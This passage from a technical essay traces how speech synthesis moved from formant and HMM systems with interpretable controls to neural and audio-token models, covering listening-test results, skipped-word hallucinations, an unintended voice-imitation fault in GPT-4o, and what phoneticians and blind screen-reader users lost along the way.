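Kazumi and colleagues trained the directions and the speech model together on nine speakers. Ten listeners rated the resulting speech as more natural, with a mean opinion score of 3.05 compared with 2.45 or less for the two older versions, but the two weights still had no names.

Multiple regression starts with the names. Masuko, Kobayashi and Miyanaga (2004), in *A style control technique for HMM-based speech synthesis*, made the mean of each state depend on a short list of style values. Written out for state i, the formula is

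μᵢ = bᵢ + v₁rᵢ₁ + v₂rᵢ₂ + … + v_L rᵢ_L

where bᵢ is a baseline, the v values are the user's settings, and each r is the change in the means that goes with one unit of a setting. The formula has nearly the same form as the one for eigenvoices. The difference is in the training. People first rate the recordings for qualities such as age or brightness, these ratings supply the v values, and the program learns only b and r. With eigenvoices, the program finds the directions itself and leaves the user to work out what they do. (Much later neural systems that learn their controls without labels have a similar problem.)

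*A technique for controlling voice quality of synthetic speech* (Tachibana, Nose and colleagues, 2006) used three scales: smooth to non-smooth, warm to cold, and high-pitched to low-pitched. Listening tests showed that users could change these qualities intuitively. But "warm" means whatever the raters heard as warm in those recordings. If the warm voices were also slower and nobody rated speed, turning up the warmth will slow the speech down.

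The size of a unit also depends on the recordings. *A Style Control Technique for HMM-Based Expressive Speech Synthesis* (Nose, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2007) let users set the degree of an emotion. *A perceptual expressivity modeling technique for speech synthesis based on multiple-regression HSMM* (Nose and Kobayashi, 2011) later pointed out that an emotion's intensity in HMM speech depended completely on the training database. If the actor had sounded only mildly joyful, speech set to full joy would sound mild. The paper's method added listeners' ratings of how expressive the recordings sounded, which helped when the training data were heavily biased.

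### Control by tongue position

A phonetician would rather have a control with a physical unit. Ling, Richmond and colleagues, in *Articulatory Control of HMM-based Parametric Speech Synthesis Driven by Phonetic Knowledge* (2008), used centimetres. They recorded a British man reading 1,263 sentences with six small sensors on his tongue, lips and lower front teeth. Their model predicts the positions of the sensors from the text along with the sound, and computes the mean of the spectral values in state j as

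A_j·y + μ_j

where y holds the sensor positions and A_j is a table of numbers that converts a movement into a change in the spectrum. A user can move the tongue before the system computes the final spectrum.

They tested this on "bet", "hem", "led", "peck" and "set", whose vowel lies between those of "sit" and "sat". They raised or lowered the tongue in steps of half a centimetre, up to 1.5 centimetres each way, and asked 20 listeners to write down the words they heard. Raising the tongue made listeners more likely to write words with the vowel in "sit", and lowering it made them more likely to write words with the vowel in "sat", as phonetics predicts.

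However, a clear change of vowel took a shift of about 1 centimetre, which is more than the distance between these vowels in the man's own speech. The recordings also take a lot of time and expertise. Users can control only what the sensors cover. The system has no sensor on the soft palate, which opens and closes the passage to the nose, so users can't control how nasal a sound is.

### F1 and F2 return

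*Formant-controlled HMM-based Speech Synthesis* (Lei, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2011) replaced the tongue positions with F1 and F2, because software can measure formants from ordinary recordings. The system was trained on 1,200 sentences from one man. Given a text, it first predicts a curve for each formant. Users can change these curves at any point, and 100 learned tables convert the result into 40 line spectral frequencies and a gain value for a high-quality vocoder. The statistical model supplies everything else in the sentence, which Klatt's users had to get right themselves.

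When training started with all the tables' entries at zero, some stayed close to zero, so moving a formant would have had almost no effect. This was probably because the label already identified the vowel, so the formants added little information. Lei and colleagues fixed this by first making the tables account for each frame's difference from the average of all the speech, instead of from the average for that state.

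For the listening test, they used the same five words in the sentence "Please say … again" and always shifted the two formants together. Each step towards "sat" raised F1 by 50 hertz and lowered F2 by 100. Each step towards "sit" lowered F1 and raised F2 by 100 hertz each. Every word had seven versions, one unshifted and three shifted in each direction.

Twenty listeners heard all 35 sentences and wrote down the word. Two or three steps in either direction clearly changed the vowel to the one in "sat" or "sit".

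Quality hardly suffered. With no shift, listeners preferred the formant system to an ordinary HMM system 52.2% to 47.8%. Lei and colleagues then shifted "set" towards "sat" or "sit" and compared the result with the ordinary system's own "sat" or "sit". Listeners preferred the ordinary version 53.3% to 46.7%. Neither difference was significant, although the second test used only ten pairs of sentences and could have missed a small loss.

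This is good evidence that a user could steer a vowel through F1 and F2. It is weaker evidence that the system could replace Klatt's program in perception research, as Lei and colleagues hoped. They did not measure the formants in the finished speech, so a requested increase of 200 hertz may have produced an increase of only 120. They also did not test changing F1 while holding F2 constant.

### When the label and the control disagree

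In both systems, when a user moved the tongue or the formants towards "sat", the label still read "set", and the label determined many of the stored means. Ling, Richmond and Yamagishi (2012), in *Articulatory Control of HMM-Based Parametric Speech Synthesis Using Feature-Space-Switched Multiple Regression*, identified this conflict as one reason tongue control had been weak. Another was that the system used the same conversion table however far the tongue moved. They removed the vowel's identity from the labels and let the tongue's position determine the mixture of 64 tables.

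To test the change, they replaced every vowel in 63 sentences with the one in "bet" and tried to recover the original vowels from the man's recorded tongue movements. They then compared the spectrum with the real recording:

| System | Error for the changed vowels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary HMM, told that every vowel is the one in "bet" | 1.031 |
| Earlier tongue control | 0.877 |
| New tongue control | 0.614 |
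| Ordinary HMM, told the correct vowels | 0.607 |

Ling and colleagues trained the new system without any sentence containing the vowel in "but", yet it could still produce the vowel when given suitable tongue movements. Listeners identified the vowel correctly 66% of the time, against 35% for an ordinary HMM system also trained without it. The tongue movements came from a separate model whose training data included the vowel, so the new system had to predict only the sound.

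Ling and colleagues expected that keeping more information in the labels would make the speech more natural but give the user less control. The speech also sounded significantly less natural when the system predicted tongue movements from text than when it used recorded ones.

### How these systems do on the five tests

| | Unit selection | Ordinary HMM synthesis | HMM synthesis with F1 and F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
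| Meaning | Pitch, duration, power | F0 and duration, but little in the spectrum | F0, duration, F1, F2 |
| Accuracy | Nearest suitable recording | High for F0 and duration | Vowels change as intended, formants unmeasured |
| Independence | Low | High between F0, duration and spectrum | Unknown between F1 and F2 |
| Coverage | Whatever the speaker recorded | Good vocoder, muffled by averaging | Much the same |
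| Traceability | To one recorded fragment | To an average of many frames | To an average and a conversion table |

Eigenvoice controls have no clear meaning. Labelled controls are meaningful in a looser sense, because people agree on which direction makes a voice sound "warm", but there is no unit for checking how accurate the control is.

In Klatt's program, the parameters that a person could understand also produced the sound. The formant system of Lei and colleagues uses separate parameters for these two purposes. F1 and F2 have a clear meaning but leave out most of what a listener hears, while the 40 line spectral frequencies describe the spectrum well but are hard to interpret. A user can therefore have both meaningful control and good speech, as long as the tables linking the two sets of parameters are right.

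Those tables also make errors harder to trace. An engineer who hears a bad vowel in an HMM voice can still read the label, follow the questions in the decision tree to an end point and find the mean stored there. The trees in Lei and colleagues' conventional baseline system had 2,222 end points. But each mean blends many recorded frames, so there may be no single bad recording to remove and no hand-written rule to correct. The engineer can fix a wrong label, change the recordings or retrain the voice.

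## What did neural synthesis gain, and what disappeared from view?

Neural networks took over the parts of a speech synthesizer one after another, according to *Statistical approach to speech synthesis* (Tokuda, 2019), a keynote talk by one of the main developers of HMM synthesis. From 2013, networks replaced the decision trees and stored means, but they still predicted parameters for an ordinary vocoder. WaveNet then replaced the vocoder. Tacotron and similar systems later replaced text analysis and timing.

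Speech recognition engineers in the 1980s joked that their system improved whenever they fired a linguist. In Tokuda's version, the synthesizer improves whenever someone fires a speech technology researcher. In his slides, he also notes that HMM systems are easier to troubleshoot because their designers can build prior knowledge into the model explicitly, whereas in a neural network that knowledge often enters through initialization and training.

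### WaveNet removes the spectral parameters

Digital speech is a list of numbers, at least 16,000 per second, and each number is the height of the sound wave at one instant. WaveNet predicts each number, or sample, from the ones before it. As van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, write it, the probability of a whole waveform is

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

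At each step, the network gives a probability to each of 256 possible values for the next sample. The program draws one of them at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the waveform and repeats the process. The 256 values lie closer together near silence, because the system first rescales every sample:

f(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + 255·|x|) / ln(256)

A sample at 1% of the maximum height ends up 23% of the way along the new scale, so quiet sounds keep most of their detail.

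Klatt's resonators also compute each sample from earlier ones, but they use only the last two, and the formant frequency can be calculated from their constants. In the text-to-speech version of WaveNet, each sample depends on the previous 240 milliseconds, or 3,840 samples at 16,000 per second, through 30 layers of learned weights, and no formula converts those weights into the second formant frequency, F2.

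WaveNet still needed several named quantities as inputs. One program turned the text into labels much like those of an HMM system, another predicted how long each speech sound should last, and a third could predict F0. When van den Oord and colleagues left out F0, the individual sounds were still natural, but the system sometimes stressed the wrong words. They suggest that WaveNet's 240 milliseconds of context is too short to capture the rise and fall of pitch across a sentence. Adding the F0 predictor, which works in steps of 5 milliseconds and so can cover longer stretches, solved the problem.

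A user could still edit the F0 (pitch) curve and the durations before WaveNet produced the sound, but the WaveNet paper's listening tests measured naturalness, not whether the speech followed an edited curve. HMM systems had already replaced F2, the second formant, with coefficients describing the shape of the spectrum. WaveNet removed those coefficients, along with the parameters for noise in the voice.

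In return, WaveNet captured much more of what a microphone picks up. Van den Oord and colleagues trained one network on 44 hours of speech from 109 people and selected a speaker by giving the network that person's number. It reproduced the speakers' voices, breathing and mouth movements, as well as the acoustics of the recordings. Engineers didn't have to define a parameter for breathing, but this also left them without a control for making the breaths quieter.

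### Tacotron removes durations, F0 and phonetic symbols

Preparing WaveNet's inputs took a pronunciation dictionary, an elaborate text-analysis program and people who understood both. Wang, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues (2017), in *Tacotron*, replaced most of this with one network that learns from pairs of texts and recordings. The Google team trained it on 24.6 hours of speech from one professional speaker. Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, describe its successor, Tacotron 2, which works as follows:

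1. An encoder turns each letter of the text into a list of 512 numbers that also reflects the letters around it.
2. For each frame of speech (12.5 milliseconds), an attention network gives every letter a weight. The weights add up to 1.
3. A decoder takes the weighted mixture of letters and the previous frame, and predicts the next frame of a mel spectrogram.
4. The decoder also estimates the probability that the utterance is over, and stops when this exceeds 0.5.
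5. A modified WaveNet turns the finished spectrogram into sound.

The second step replaces the duration rules. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the encoded letters, the mixture for frame t is

c(t) = a₁(t)·h₁ + a₂(t)·h₂ + a₃(t)·h₃ + …

where each a is a weight. When Tacotron 2 reads "bet", most of the weight should start on "b", move to "e" and end on "t". If it stays on "e" for eight frames, the vowel lasts about 100 milliseconds. A person can read this duration from the weights afterwards, but there is no duration to set beforehand, because the network chooses the weights while it is speaking.

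F0 and the phonetic symbols disappeared too. The network has to learn from its recordings that "ea" stands for different vowels in "bread" and "bead". Google still spelled out numbers before training, so that "16" became "sixteen", and Tokuda notes that hand-written rules were still the usual method for this step in 2019.

The mel spectrogram is the only acoustic description left in the system. It has 80 values per frame, or 6,400 per second, and each is the energy in one frequency band. A vowel's formants appear as peaks, and F0 as the spacing between narrow ridges. A person can therefore understand what the values mean, which was mostly not true of mel-cepstral coefficients.

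The spectrogram is still hard to control by hand. The bands near F2 are about 60 hertz apart, so raising F2 from 1,450 to 1,700 hertz means moving a peak up by about four bands. But sliding that part of the spectrogram up also moves the ridges, which should stay at multiples of F0. The user would instead have to weaken some ridges and strengthen others by the right amounts in every frame of the vowel.

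### Audio tokens replace the spectrogram

Many current systems predict audio tokens instead of a spectrogram. They do this with a language model, the kind of network that writes text by predicting the next word or part of a word. The tokens come from a neural codec, a network that compresses audio. Its encoder turns a short slice of sound into a list of numbers and finds the closest match in a learned table, the codebook. The token is the position of that match in the table. A decoder turns a series of tokens back into sound.

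The language model receives the text and predicts the tokens one at a time. The formula is the same as WaveNet's, with the text as an additional input and tokens in place of samples. The program again draws each token at random from the predicted probabilities, so the same text can produce different speech each time.

Suppose a codebook has 1,024 entries, and a slice of the vowel in "bet" becomes token 417. The numbering is arbitrary, so token 418 may well be part of an "s". An F2 of 1,460 hertz, by contrast, is always slightly higher than one of 1,450. Training filled the table with whatever entries made the reconstructed speech sound most like the original, so the codec's developers didn't decide what entry 417 should represent. A single token can carry information about the vowel, the pitch, the speaker and the room.

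A codec therefore removes even the spectrogram, where an engineer could have looked for F2. The engineer can still decode the tokens and measure F2 in the resulting sound, as in a recording of a person, but cannot change F2 by editing the tokens.

Neural synthesis let users specify a voice easily by providing a sample of it. The conversational model *PersonaPlex* (2026), for example, takes a written description of its role and a recording of the voice it should use. Copying a voice with Klatt's program would have taken a user days of careful measurement, and the result would have been less convincing.

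### How much better did the speech sound?

The papers that introduced WaveNet and Tacotron all reported mean opinion scores for US English. Google had trained each set of systems on speech from a professional speaker:

| | WaveNet paper (2016) | Tacotron paper (2017) | Tacotron 2 paper (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parametric | 3.67 | 3.69 | 3.49 |
| Concatenative | 3.86 | 4.09 | 4.17 |
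| New system | 4.21 | 3.82 | 4.53 |
| Human recording | 4.55 | not reported | 4.58 |

Scores are comparable only within a column. The first Tacotron scored lower than the concatenative voice, probably in part because it used Griffin-Lim, a simple signal-processing method, to turn spectrograms into sound. Tacotron 2 used WaveNet instead, and the difference between its score and that of the recordings was within the margin of error. When listeners compared the two directly, they preferred the recordings by 0.27 on a scale from −3 to +3. In their comments, they mostly blamed occasional mispronunciations.

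Shen and colleagues also tested a WaveNet that used the older linguistic inputs, and it scored 4.34. So Tacotron 2, which had fewer named quantities, sounded better, at least on sentences similar to its training data. On 37 news headlines, Tacotron 2 scored 4.15 and the WaveNet scored 4.14. Tacotron 2 sounded more human but had trouble with names. With the older design, an engineer could have added those names to the dictionary.

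None of these tests included a formant synthesizer. Malisz and colleagues did include one in 2019, and they also measured whether listeners understood the words. They compared six versions of a British man's speech:

- his own recordings;
- copy synthesis with MagPhase, a good signal-processing vocoder;
- copy synthesis from a mel spectrogram with Griffin-Lim;
- Merlin, a statistical parametric system that uses neural networks to predict parameters for MagPhase;
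- DCTTS, a system similar to Tacotron that uses Griffin-Lim;
- OVE III, a rule-based formant synthesizer.

In the first experiment, a naturalness test on 40 sentences, listeners nearly always rated the formant synthesizer lowest. Merlin did best among the text-to-speech systems, but listeners rated it above the human recording in only 0.38% of comparisons.

In the second experiment, 20 listeners heard words in a fixed sentence. For each word, they pressed one of two buttons as quickly as they could to choose between that word and another that differed by one sound. Each listener heard 100 words in all six versions, which gave 2,000 answers per version.

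| Version | Wrong answers | Reaction time compared with the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 2.6% | – |
| MagPhase copy | 2.5% | No significant difference |
| Merlin | 3.0% | No significant difference |
| Griffin-Lim copy | 4.0% | No significant difference |
| DCTTS | 5.8% | Slower |
| OVE III (formant) | 6.0% | Slowest |

Listeners made more than twice as many errors with the formant synthesizer as with the recordings, about 120 compared with 52. They also took roughly 9% longer to respond to it, if the paper's logarithms are natural ones. This extra effort might affect the results of hearing studies that use synthetic speech.

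But using a neural network did not by itself fix the problem. DCTTS, which generated speech from text with the newer kind of network, was nearly as hard to understand as OVE III. In a smaller pilot study, listeners chose the wrong word 9% of the time with DCTTS and 7% with OVE III. Malisz and colleagues attributed DCTTS's poor result to mispronunciations. Merlin, which kept F0 and a conventional vocoder, did much better in both studies.

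None of the six versions used a neural vocoder, because neural vocoders needed a lot of computing power at the time, so the experiment probably understates how natural the best systems of 2019 sounded. It also included no edited speech. Malisz and colleagues showed that modern synthesis could replace formant synthesis as a source of clear speech, but not yet as a way to make a vowel with a chosen F2.

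The basic MOS test has become saturated, so its scores are less informative about the systems of 2025 and 2026. Developers now also rely on automatic measures such as word error rate. To calculate it, a speech recognizer transcribes the output and a program counts the missing, added and wrong words. In *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*, Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026) describe Qwen3-TTS and VoxCPM2, two recent models with downloadable weights, as state of the art on this measure and on similarity to a target speaker. Both had average error rates below 3% on texts of under 500 words, and some of those errors may be the recognizer's. Their results were much worse on longer texts, for a reason related to how they track their position in the text.

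### Skipped and repeated words

A rule-based synthesizer works through a list of speech sounds, and an HMM system works through a chain of states, so neither can skip a word in its sequence. Tacotron has no such guarantee, because its place in the text depends on attention weights that it recomputes for every frame.

*Initial investigation of an encoder-decoder end-to-end TTS framework* (2019) links the common errors to faults in these weights. The speech is muffled when the weight spreads over many letters. The system skips text when the weight jumps ahead and repeats text when it jumps back. In a simplified version of Tacotron, the weight often got stuck in one place for many frames, which made the speech hard to understand.

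Tacotron 2 reduces these errors by also giving the attention network its weights from earlier steps. When Shen and colleagues tested it on 100 sentences, it skipped words in one, repeated words in none, and mispronounced words in six. The prosody sounded wrong in 23.

Harder texts caused more errors. *FastSpeech* (Ren, Qin and colleagues, 2019) tested systems on 50 sentences full of single letters, codes and repeated digits, such as "22222222 hello 22222222". Its version of Tacotron 2 made skipping or repetition errors in 12 of the 50 (24%), and Transformer TTS, another system with learned attention, did so in 17 (34%). These rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary text, and they vary with the training data. *ProDiff* (2022) repeated the test with 50 difficult sentences, and Tacotron 2 failed on seven after training on one set of recordings and on 12 after training on another.

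FastSpeech made no such errors on the 50 sentences. It predicts a duration for every speech sound before it makes the spectrogram, much as older systems did, so no sound can drop out of the sequence. Ren and colleagues still took the training durations from the attention weights of a Transformer TTS model. Listeners rated FastSpeech at 3.84 and Tacotron 2 at 3.86, so restoring an explicit duration barely reduced naturalness.

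Other researchers kept the learned alignment but restricted it. The system in *Initial investigation of an encoder-decoder end-to-end TTS framework* only lets the alignment move forward one step at a time, which rules out skips and repeats. It still stretched some vowels and sometimes produced the wrong speech sound even though the alignment looked acceptable. *Regotron* (2022) adds a penalty during training when the alignment moves backwards. This reduced errors of every type, but strings such as "Http" and ".dll" remained unintelligible. Engineers can therefore often see from the attention weights where a word went missing, but a clean alignment does not rule out other mistakes.

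Language models that predict audio tokens brought back the problem of keeping speech aligned with the text. They have no separate component for alignment. They have many attention heads, parts of the network that each control which earlier text or sound the model uses. During training, a few of these heads come to track the text, although designers don't choose which ones. When this tracking fails, the model may skip a passage, repeat one or speak words that are not in the text. Researchers call these errors hallucinations.

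An error can also spread, because each new token depends on the previous ones. *Experience-Calibrated Contrastive Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) distinguishes the point where a hallucination starts from its later spread. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that hallucinations are more common when the model is uncertain about what comes next.

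Some fixes change the training. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Stability Hallucinations in LLM-Based TTS Models via Attention Guidance*, devised a score for how continuously CosyVoice2 follows the text and trained the model to improve that score. *AlignDPO* (2026) strengthens the attention heads that track the text while training the model to prefer better recordings of a sentence over worse ones. The hallucination rate with this method was 11.3%, a fairly modest improvement on the 15.0% from preference training alone.

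Wang, Durmuş and colleagues at the company Argmax monitored Qwen3-TTS while it spoke, without changing the model itself. They found the attention heads that track the text and divided each text into equal parts. Their program counts how many steps the model spends on each part, and reports a skip if the count is far too low or a hallucination if it is far too high. The program then goes back to where the error began, changes the random numbers and forces attention to follow the text until the model is past the difficult point.

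They tested this on 144 texts from call-centre conversations and had the model read each one ten times. About 10% of the readings by the smaller Qwen3-TTS model contained at least one long skip (ten words or more) or one long hallucination (20 words or more). The word error rates were:

| Length of text | Average, unmonitored | Worst of ten, unmonitored | Average, monitored | Worst of ten, monitored |
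|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 words | 2.7% | 5.4% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| 500–1,000 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| 1,000–1,500 | 4.2% | 11.2% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Over 1,500 | 16.6% | 35.2% | 2.9% | 3.4% |

This restores some traceability. Within seconds of the model losing its place, an engineer can find the moment it happened, but still can't say why it happened in that reading and not in the other nine. The remedy is to generate the reading again under supervision, whereas Klatt's engineer could fix every word with the same fault by moving a "d" to the right list.

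Monitoring also doesn't always work. A larger version of Qwen3-TTS did worse than the smaller one on long texts, with an average error rate of 29.9%, which monitoring reduced to 2.8%. But when VoxCPM2 read texts of over 1,300 words, 70% of its readings contained a long skip or hallucination, and monitoring only reduced this to 57%. Forcing attention to follow the text all the time reduced it to 34%. The researchers suspect that the model itself can't stay coherent for that long.

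### When GPT-4o used the user's voice

Speaker identity can go wrong in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a model that processes text, images and sound in a single network, describes rare cases in testing where the model unintentionally imitated the user's voice. In a clip of one case that OpenAI released, Futurism reports, the model shouts "No!" for no apparent reason and then continues in a voice very like the user's.

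Klatt's synthesizer could not have imitated a user, because it has no input for anyone else's voice. If it had suddenly sounded like a different person, an engineer could have looked for the parameter that changed. OpenAI's report gives no cause for GPT-4o's imitation. One plausible explanation is that GPT-4o took its own voice from a sample at the start of the conversation, and the user's speech was part of the same conversation. A network that can continue in one recorded voice can also continue in another, so it has to learn which one to follow.

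OpenAI trained the model further on examples in which the correct response always used the approved voice. It also added a second program that checks the output as the model speaks and ends the conversation if the voice is not the one selected. This limits the harm without requiring anyone to understand why the voice changed. In OpenAI's own tests, the program detected every meaningful deviation. Its precision was 0.96 in English, so about one alarm in 25 was false. OpenAI still described unintentional voice generation as a weakness of the model.

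Similar failures occur in open models, where outsiders can measure them. Wang, Durmuş and colleagues gave Qwen3-TTS up to two minutes of a person's speech to copy. They compared the output with that person's voice in eight-second windows, using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. With the longest samples, the worst window scored 0.01. In the lowest-scoring passages, the researchers heard the voice switch to a different speaker or become severely distorted. Averaging the score over the whole recording mostly hid these passages. Monitoring the alignment raised the worst score to 0.47, which suggests that losing the text and losing the voice are related.

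Newer conversational models are full-duplex, meaning they listen and speak at the same time, so the user's voice reaches them continuously. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) studies how the internal activity of such models persistently encodes who is speaking, and treats this as a privacy risk. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers its full-duplex models, released in July 2026. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to misuse the models without the surrounding safeguards, the models still complied with its policies on voice cloning and impersonation. That is encouraging, but the 2024 problem arose without anyone asking for an imitation, and OpenAI gives no figure for how often unrequested imitation happens in either model.

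### Which quantities disappeared?

The table below compares four generations of synthesizer in their basic form. WaveNet's 2016 text-to-speech system falls between the second and third because it kept F0, durations and phonetic labels but lost the vocoder's measures of voice quality. Developers have also restored some of what was removed. For instance, Ren and colleagues gave FastSpeech phonetic symbols instead of letters to reduce mispronunciations.

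| | Formant synthesis | HMM synthesis | Tacotron 2 | Audio-token models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | Set in hertz | Predicted in hertz, editable | Visible in the spectrogram, no setting | Measurable only in the finished sound |
| Duration | Set in milliseconds | Predicted for each state, editable | Readable from the attention weights afterwards | Roughly readable from a few attention heads |
| Formants | Set in hertz | Spread across spectral coefficients | Visible in the spectrogram, no setting | Measurable only in the finished sound |
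| Voice quality | Settings for breath noise, and later for tilt and open quotient | A few values for noise | Mixed into the spectrogram | Mixed into the tokens |
| Pronunciation | Phonetic symbols, editable | Phonetic symbols, editable | Learned from spelling | Usually learned from spelling |
| Speaker identity | Spread over many known settings | Stored means, sometimes with adjustable weights | Fixed by the training recordings | Copied from a sample or chosen from a list |

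## Who lost a tool they were using?

Most people who hear synthetic speech have never set a formant, so they lost nothing when the setting disappeared. Phoneticians, some blind computer users and perhaps voice therapists did lose something. Their complaints about neural voices also include delay, skipped words and abandoned software, which are separate from the loss of control.

### Phoneticians

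Phoneticians still need series of sounds that, like Liberman's, differ in only one acoustic cue. They also make speech with a normal melody but no recognizable words to show how much listeners can learn from prosody alone. And they test theories of intonation by turning the predicted pitch curves into sound.

Speech researchers kept using formant synthesizers and programs that edit recordings after WaveNet appeared in 2016. The best known of these programs is Praat, free software from the University of Amsterdam. It can change pitch and timing with PSOLA (pitch-synchronous overlap-add), a method from around 1990. PSOLA cuts a recording into short overlapping pieces, one for each cycle of the vocal folds, and changes the spacing between them. In a voice at 100 hertz, the pieces start 10 milliseconds apart. Moving them to 8 milliseconds apart raises the pitch to 125 hertz. A 200-millisecond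 vowel then needs 25 pieces instead of 20, so the program repeats five. The formants barely move because each piece keeps its shape.

PSOLA can't set the second formant (F2), but Praat has other functions that can, including a version of Klatt's synthesizer. *Wavebender GAN*, by Beck, Wennberg and colleagues, calls both formant synthesis and PSOLA outdated and warns that findings based on them may not hold for natural speech.

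Liberman's painted syllables illustrate the worry. In human speech, "b" and "d" differ in their bursts of noise as well as in the movement of F2. The painted syllables had only the movement, so listeners had to rely on it. This shows that people can use F2 to tell the consonants apart, but they may depend on it less when they also hear a burst. Formant speech also takes more effort to understand, as the 2019 comparison showed, so an experiment on attention or memory could end up measuring the effort of listening to the voice.

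Neural speech largely removes that problem, but phoneticians couldn't simply switch to it. In *The speech synthesis phoneticians need is both realistic and controllable*, Malisz, Henter and colleagues argue that engineers had pursued realism while phoneticians wanted control. Engineers found that speech improved when they modelled less of it explicitly and used more data, but the explicit models had provided that control. Newer systems could learn to control a speaker's age or emotional state, but these are hard to define acoustically. Malisz and colleagues say engineers had so far ignored low-level acoustic controls because they mostly built systems for commercial use, so publicly funded universities would probably have to develop them.

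That account of the incentives is convincing, but it slightly overstates the neglect. Lei and colleagues put F1 and F2 back into an HMM synthesizer in 2011, with perception research in mind. The split also predates neural synthesis. Malisz and colleagues date it at least to concatenative synthesis, which phoneticians mostly couldn't use either.

Even with better controls, a neural voice might be a poor substitute for a human one. In *Natural Choice*, Pandey, Le Maguer and colleagues compared 100 sentences from an American woman with 100 from each of two Tacotron voices. They measured 20 acoustic properties of certain consonants and the vowels after them, and trained a classifier to tell similar consonants apart. The classifier could distinguish "s" from "sh" perfectly in all three voices using only the shape of the spectrum. For "f" and the "th" in "thin", the length of the noise alone gave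 75% accuracy in one Tacotron voice and 80% in the other, but it was not among the best clues in the woman's voice.

An experimenter who used Tacotron to study how people distinguish "fin" from "thin" might therefore be studying a quirk of Tacotron. But these consonants are hard to tell apart in human speech too. With all 20 measurements, the classifier was right 55% of the time for the woman's voice, barely better than guessing. Pandey and colleagues did not test whether listeners notice the difference.

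Phoneticians complain almost entirely about control. Their old tools still run, and Praat is free. But they missed out on 20 years of improvement in sound quality, at least in experiments where they had to set F2 to a chosen value. Several groups have since built neural tools for them. Neural synthesis has helped with other experiments. Malisz and colleagues point out that synthesizers can now produce hesitations, breaths and the small noises people make while listening. Speakers rarely produce these on request in a laboratory.

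### Blind screen-reader users

A screen reader is a program that speaks the contents of a screen. Practised users often set it to several times the speed of normal speech. Samuel Proulx, an accessibility expert who uses a screen reader, writes in *The State of Modern AI Text To Speech Systems* (2026) that many blind people listen at 800 to 900 words per minute or more. Proulx also says that most blind users of Western English prefer Eloquence, a formant synthesizer last updated in 2003.

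Measured speeds are much lower on average. Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner (2021), in *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates*, tested 1,409 volunteers with one Apple voice. The test sped up the voice after a set of correct answers and slowed it after mistakes, to find the fastest speed each person could follow. The average was 301 words per minute for visually impaired people and 297 for sighted people. The average for visually impaired people is a poor guide to the fastest listeners, because fewer than half of the 268 visually impaired participants used a screen reader, and those with more years of practice did better, especially if they were young.

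Many users believe that formant voices stay clearer at high speed, and the evidence is mixed. In *On the Comprehension of Extremely Fast Synthetic Speech*, Trouvain (2007) played German texts to two blind students at up to 17.5 syllables per second, compared with two to seven in normal speech. The students said they understood the formant voice at every speed. At the top speed they could not follow a diphone voice, which joins short recorded pieces. Trouvain had shortened the sounds of both voices evenly, and suggested that the faults at the joins become more disruptive when they come closer together. But the students used that formant voice every day, and they rated their own comprehension. Even they found the top speed exhausting after about half an hour.

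Practice probably explains much of this result. *Comprehension of Ultra-Fast Speech* (Moos and Trouvain, 2007) compared formant speech with sped-up human speech. Blind listeners understood the formant speech best, while sighted listeners, who heard slower versions, understood it worst.

*On the Intelligibility of Fast Synthesized Speech for Individuals with Early-Onset Blindness* (Stent, Syrdal and Mishra, 2011) reports a larger test with 36people who had been blind since early childhood. They typed out sentences played at 300 to 550 words per minute, which were nonsense so that listeners couldn't guess words from context. One formant synthesizer's male voice scored above 0.8 out of 1 at every speed. But across the two formant and two unit-selection systems, the type of synthesis showed only a trend that was not statistically significant. In a web test with 355 listeners and eight synthesizers,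 at 200 to 450 words per minute, unit selection did better.

None of these tests included a neural voice, and no published controlled comparison seems to have included one at high speed. Neural voices may well have trouble at such speeds. At 17.5 syllables per second, a syllable lasts 57 milliseconds, fewer than five of Tacotron 2's frames, and ordinary training recordings contain no speech that fast. A program could avoid this by generating speech at normal speed and speeding it up afterwards, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the result practised listeners understand.

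For now, the best evidence is what users report. Proulx tried adding two small neural models, Supertonic and Kitten TTS, to the free screen reader NVDA. The resulting complaints have several different causes:

| Complaint | Details | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing settings | No breathiness, roughness or head size, and a speed setting with uneven results | Yes |
| Errors | Skipped words, misread numbers, short phrases cut off | Partly, because errors are harder to trace and correct |
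| Delay | Neither model could start until it had a whole chunk of text | No |
| Extra software | About 103 added packages for Kitten TTS and just over 30 for Supertonic | No |
| Eloquence's age | Needs workarounds on modern computers and has security flaws that nobody can fix | No |

The missing settings have practical uses. The head size setting makes a voice sound like a larger or smaller person's, mainly by shifting all the formants in the same direction. Screen readers can also change the voice to convey formatting, for instance by raising the pitch for a capital letter. This works only if the pitch change is predictable and leaves the words just as clear. These users need controls that pass the tests of accuracy and independence, but most don't need F2 in hertz.

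Errors matter more to someone who cannot check the screen. A blind person who hears a wrong digit in a phone number may have to go back and listen to the digits one by one. Kitten TTS made somewhat fewer errors than Supertonic. Proulx attributes this to Kitten's use of a fixed program to convert text into speech sounds. The program is part of eSpeak, an older synthesizer popular with blind users.

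Delay is a serious problem for screen-reader users, but it is not specific to neural synthesis. *Text-to-speech for individuals with vision loss* (Podsiadło and Chahar, 2016) reports a Google study of 90 daily users in England, the United States and Spain, done before neural voices were available. In group discussions, participants ranked intelligibility (including at high speed) first and delay second. They also wanted natural speech, provided it did not worsen either. Experienced users preferred a consistently robotic voice to one that was meant to sound human and sometimes didn't.

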